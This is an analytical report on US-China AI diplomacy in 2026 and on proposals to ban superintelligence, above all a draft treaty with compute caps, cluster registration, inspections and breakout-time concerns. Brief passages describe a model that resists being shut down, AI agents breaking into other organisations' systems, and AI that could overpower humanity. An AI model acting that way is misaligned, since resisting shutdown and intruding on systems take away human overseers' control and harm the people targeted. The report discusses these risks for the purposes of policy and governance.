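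The plan to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage gives governments two reasons to negotiate. Each would like the other to stop threatening its data centres, and neither wants terrorists to have powerful AI. Unlike export controls, deterrence could also restrain the United States, because China could threaten American projects in return. But sabotage between two nuclear powers could start a war, especially if one of them mistook an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project.

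Since 2025, Washington has shown that it can trade export controls for other benefits. It suspended the Affiliates Rule and licensed H20 chips while bargaining over Chinese rare earths, and it allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue. None of these deals required China to do anything about AI safety, and the United States used up some of its leverage in making them.

The bargaining argument also conflicts with the argument about time. A government that needs its lead so it has time to be careful cannot trade it away in a negotiation, unless the deal slows both sides. And if Chinese companies are not ordering H200s, Washington would have to offer something they want more, such as Nvidia's newest chips or EUV machines, which would be a much bigger concession.

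### The talks of 2026

Critics also fear that controls will make China refuse to discuss AI safety at all, but so far it has not. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). But they signed nothing on AI that month, and by September the chips Washington had licensed were still not reaching China (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Teams from the two countries discussed AI in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

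At the White House on 24 September, Xi said China and the US had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts this with Trump, who had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" and was arguing for unfettered development. Xi may well mean it, but a country that is behind also has a selfish reason to favour limits, because they would hold back the leader more.

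The United States and China agreed at the summit to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, and that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

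The chip rule of 16 November tested this, because Washington announced it three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but in the same statement asked Washington to return to consultation.

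Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI when he met Trump, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. Xinhua's account mentions human control of AI in general, but not military AI or chips.

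Earlier talks followed the same pattern. American and Chinese officials held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, seven months after Washington had tightened its chip rules. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China does sometimes break off talks in protest, but when it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, it was objecting to American arms sales to Taiwan.

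It is hard to argue that chip controls have prevented dialogue. They may still have made it less productive, since they give Chinese negotiators a grievance to raise whenever the subject is AI. There is no way to know what the two governments would have agreed without the controls. Their agreements so far would not limit the training of any model in either country. Trump's objection to regulation is enough to explain that, whatever China thinks about chips. The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

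## Bans on AI development and what they would need

Unlike anything the United States and China agreed in 2026, a ban on development would limit what their own laboratories may train.

### The proposals

The best-known call for a ban is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the institute's own polling found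 64 percent of people agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. Respondents could agree with the principle without giving anything up, and the statement does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus or how anyone would enforce the ban.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, answers those questions in far more detail. The bill by Sanders and Casar falls between the two. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI, which means systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is ten times the draft treaty's limit. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would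 then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The bill would bind only people and companies under American law.

Researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026 to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A month later, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far their rules should go, according to Breese (2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

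World leaders called for restraint at the UN that September. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words on pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. No government with a leading AI industry has endorsed a ban.

Some heads of AI companies say they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too, and Amodei took a similar position in February, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. These offers commit them to little while nobody else is pausing. Each offer also depends on knowing what rivals are doing, which makes verification the central problem.

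### What the draft treaty would require

Scher and colleagues set several limits, which vary with the size of the training run.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Any other training with more than 10^22 operations | Needs approval in advance, and may use only approved techniques |
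| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Keeping more than 16 H100e together or on one network | Only at a declared and monitored site |

Under the treaty's approval rule, a German company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors its code and data, and both an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the work in writing at the site. The treaty has a separate limit on further training because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025. Many of those models have open weights, so nobody can withdraw them, but the treaty would restrict how much anyone could improve them.

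Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, move it to a declared site if necessary and register it. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction. At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check that the owner had described them honestly.

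The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI models much cheaper to train, lets developers train them across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited kinds. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government.

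### How a fixed cap weakens

The treaty restricts research because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap ineffective. Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table shows how many operations today's algorithms would need to match a run at the cap that uses later, better algorithms.

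| Years after the cap begins | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^27 |

At the middle rate, a legal model trained in the fifth year would match one that needs 1.8 × 10^26 operations today. That is well above the 10^26 threshold at which the Biden administration wanted to require licenses for exporting model weights. To keep the cap equally strict, officials would have to cut it by about two-thirds every year.

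The limit on unmonitored clusters weakens at the same rate. After three years of algorithmic progress at the middle rate, sixteen H100s could do in about 32 days what now takes them two years. A single H100 would need 32 years to do the same work with today's algorithms, but about 65 days after five years of progress at that rate.

Progress under a ban would probably be slower than the measured rate, which researchers achieved while publishing freely and running large experiments. The treaty would restrict both. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A secret discovery of that size could make the cap outdated before officials learned of it.

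The treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it lower. Companies in the 1990s lobbied to raise the limits on computer exports because the old ones had become too strict. A safety cap instead becomes too loose, permitting more each year than was intended. Tightening it would forbid work that was legal the year before, so industry would resist, and either country could block the change after 30 days.

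A cap on training also does not restrict models that already exist. Scher and colleagues warn that once running a model could cause catastrophic harm, governments would need to control its use as well, which requires more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously pose that problem. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so while running, so that judgement already looks less secure.

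### Whether purpose could define the ban

An AI version of the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion might forbid any training intended to produce a system that could overpower humanity.

A rule about intent would not cover the accident that most worries supporters of a ban. A company that trains a model to sell as a better programming assistant would not break the rule, even if the model turned out to be good at hacking and resisted being shut down. Chlorine becomes a weapon when someone decides to use it as one, but a general AI model can acquire dangerous abilities along with useful ones without anyone intending it.

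The chemical rule also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit its stated purpose, and this part would apply better to AI. A model that reads X-rays needs medical images and a modest amount of computing. If its developer trained it on most of the internet with 10^24 operations, inspectors would have good reason to doubt the stated purpose. But the test fails for general assistants, because their legitimate purpose requires the same data and computing as a dangerous system.

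Scher and colleagues address this by presuming the forbidden purpose whenever anyone trains outside the limits. Their list of approved techniques also makes any new method illegal above 10^22 operations until officials approve it. This covers methods nobody has invented yet, as the chemical rule covers unknown poisons, but it heavily burdens harmless work. A rule about purpose would therefore work best as a supplement to numerical limits, for cases such as a developer who splits one large run into several small ones to stay under the cap.

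### Finding secret training sites

A country that signed the treaty might hide a cluster and train on it in secret. The table combines the training times and search schedule from Scher and colleagues with the power the chips alone would use, at 700 watts each.

| Size of cluster (H100e) | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Power used by the chips | When the treaty expects to have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
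| 100,000 | 3 hours | 70 megawatts | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 megawatts | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 700 kilowatts | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 70 kilowatts | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | Year 2 |

The largest data centres are easy to find because they give off a lot of heat and need substations and transmission lines, which satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100e. A government might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, so inspectors would visit smelters too.

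A site with 1,000 chips is much harder to spot from above, since it draws only as much power as a fairly large office building. It could still break the cap in 12 days, and in a year it could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, or thirty times the limit. That is less alarming than it sounds, because the cap is deliberately set below the proposal's estimate of the dangerous level. But the gap between the two shrinks as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

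For these sites, the treaty relies on records and people. Investigators could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips that owners declared. The sales records would be a poor starting point, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Hiding one percent of them would supply six secret sites of 1,000 chips each. This problem should shrink if members monitor all new production, since AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years.

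People may be the better source of evidence about secret AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the best models. Inspectors could interview them and notice if many disappeared from public work. Their proposed treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until one of its directors defected, which suggests that relying on whistleblowers can work but can take many years.

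Inspectors could also make challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 visits a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each visit unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The chemical weapons ban is stronger here, since only a three-quarters vote of its council can stop a challenge inspection. If an inspection under the AI treaty were vetoed, a suspicious government would have to rely on its own spies and, as a last resort, on what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres.

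### How long a breakout would take

A country could also cheat openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting to train a banned model. Arms control experts call the time a country would then need to build a forbidden weapon its "breakout time". The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and uranium to keep its breakout time at about a year, so that other governments would have time to respond.

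The treaty would leave AI chips in place, so a country that broke it might need very little time to build superintelligence (its "breakout time"). A single site with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days and 10^27 in about four months. The breakout time is unknown, because nobody knows how much training superintelligence would take or whether more training alone would be enough. A country would also need time to develop methods that the treaty had kept it from researching.

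Destroying the chips would lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues. They decided against it because the same chips run today's useful models. Instead, inspectors could limit how fast chips exchange data. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections than using it to answer questions, so a site with slow connections could serve customers but would need new cabling before it could train a large model. Switches could also let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, though it is hard to imagine either army accepting this.

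A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite years of sanctions.

### Why such agreements are rare

The United States proposed a ban on this scale once before. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, called for an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a nuclear bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give up its small stockpile once the system was working. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators.

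The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls, with the Security Council veto intact. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Stalin might have refused any version of it, since he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1949.

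The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. A joint AI ban has the same problem, because the leading country gives up more by stopping on the first day and the country behind has to open its secret sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to reduce this problem by proceeding in stages, starting with information sharing. It also keeps the vetoes that Baruch wanted to abolish, which would make it easier to sign but harder to enforce.

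Baruch's plan drew on an earlier American report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would constantly have to guess how a government meant to use it.

According to Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses. The paper argues that governments' ability to agree on limits depends on how easily outsiders can tell these uses apart and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. If the technology is widespread, that access exposes more military and commercial secrets. Agreement is hardest when both are true. In 1972, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union could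 limit missile silos because satellites could count them without anyone entering a base.

AI does badly on both counts. The same chips can train a model or run one, and businesses, universities and armies all use them. Several parts of the draft treaty can be read as attempts to change this. Limiting permitted work to slow connections and approved techniques would make it easier to tell from forbidden training. Keeping AI chips apart from other computers would reduce what inspectors saw by accident, and military sites could use more automatic monitoring and admit fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might see this special treatment as unfair. Chips that could reliably report their own use would help more, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these would take two to five years to develop.

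Vaynman and Volpe's argument is a good reason to expect a joint ban to be difficult, but governments may accept more exposure if they fear the technology enough. Inspectors visit ordinary factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although its members were giving up a weapon that most of them no longer wanted.

### What a ban would need from supply controls

Nuclear inspections and supplier controls cover each other's weaknesses. Until 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. Suppliers then began controlling a list of general industrial equipment that could help make a bomb. From 1997, the IAEA offered members a stronger agreement that requires them to report their exports of specialised nuclear equipment. Inspectors can use those reports to ask where a particular machine went.

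An AI ban would need supply records even more, because chips would be the main evidence of compliance. If factories had made ten million restricted chips and members had declared nine million, inspectors would know that a million were unaccounted for. Without the factory records, they could check only the chips that governments chose to declare. Monitoring would be practical because few companies make the essential parts and equipment. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues, and only ASML makes EUV machines.

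The treaty would also use access to chips to persuade countries to join. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, even between members, in case a country joined, built factories and then left. Like the ozone treaty's trade rules, this incentive works only on outsiders who need what members sell. As China's own chip industry grows, the incentive weakens for the country whose membership matters most.

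Some existing American controls would help. The rule that makes manufacturers classify advanced chips would identify them at the factory, and location checks would show where they went. The treaty measures clusters with the same formula for total processing performance (TPP) as the American rules. But its monitoring would start at about 253,000 TPP, while the November 2026 rule on rented computing starts at 12 million, 47 times as much. The bureau would also need the register of owners it still lacks.

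Transfer restrictions could make a development ban harder to enforce. Restrictions that lead Chinese companies to smuggle chips make the existing stock harder to count, and those that speed up Chinese chipmaking create factories that inspectors could enter only with Beijing's permission. Unrestricted sales would also make a ban harder to enforce, because they would leave more chips in more places. Whatever Washington decides about sales, the best preparation for a ban would be to record who owns each chip.

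The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would write into law the current prohibition on selling China the most capable chips, so that adversaries do not get them "under any circumstances", according to the Office of Sen. Banks (2026). It would also require the administration to submit an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). If the bill became law, a president could not offer China those chips in return for accepting inspections unless Congress changed the law. Congress might do so while approving a treaty, but until then Chinese negotiators would have reason to doubt any such offer.

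### Objections

Critics object that honest countries would obey a ban while dishonest ones cheated. A secret project would be possible, but it would be small and cut off from open research, and its staff might report it. Enforcement after detection is a more serious weakness. The treaty's final sanction is an attack on the violator's data centres, which is credible against a small country but could start a nuclear war if the violator were Russia, China or the United States. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind countries outside the treaty. Supporters reply that powerful governments already threaten force over technologies they fear, and that a written procedure would at least require them to explain the threat and stop when it had passed. That is a fair defence of the procedure, but the procedure wouldn't make an attack on a nuclear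 power any safer.

A ban would also deprive the world of the benefits of better AI. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But nobody could build a better general model, perhaps for decades, and patients might die of diseases that such a model would have helped cure. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think the alternative carries at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Many experts consider that estimate far too high. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably reject the treaty even with good evidence that the cap would work.

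The treaty would concentrate power in the American and Chinese governments, which would approve every substantial training run in the world, see other countries' code and data, monitor thousands of researchers, and be able to veto any change to the rules. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power even more, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but if it is decades away or impossible, the treaty would create a powerful surveillance system to prevent something that was not imminent.

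Better drafting could reduce this danger. The Executive Council could include more countries, courts could review decisions about researchers, and the treaty could expire unless its members renewed it every few years. The current draft has no end date, and relaxing it would require the agreement of the two governments it would make most powerful.
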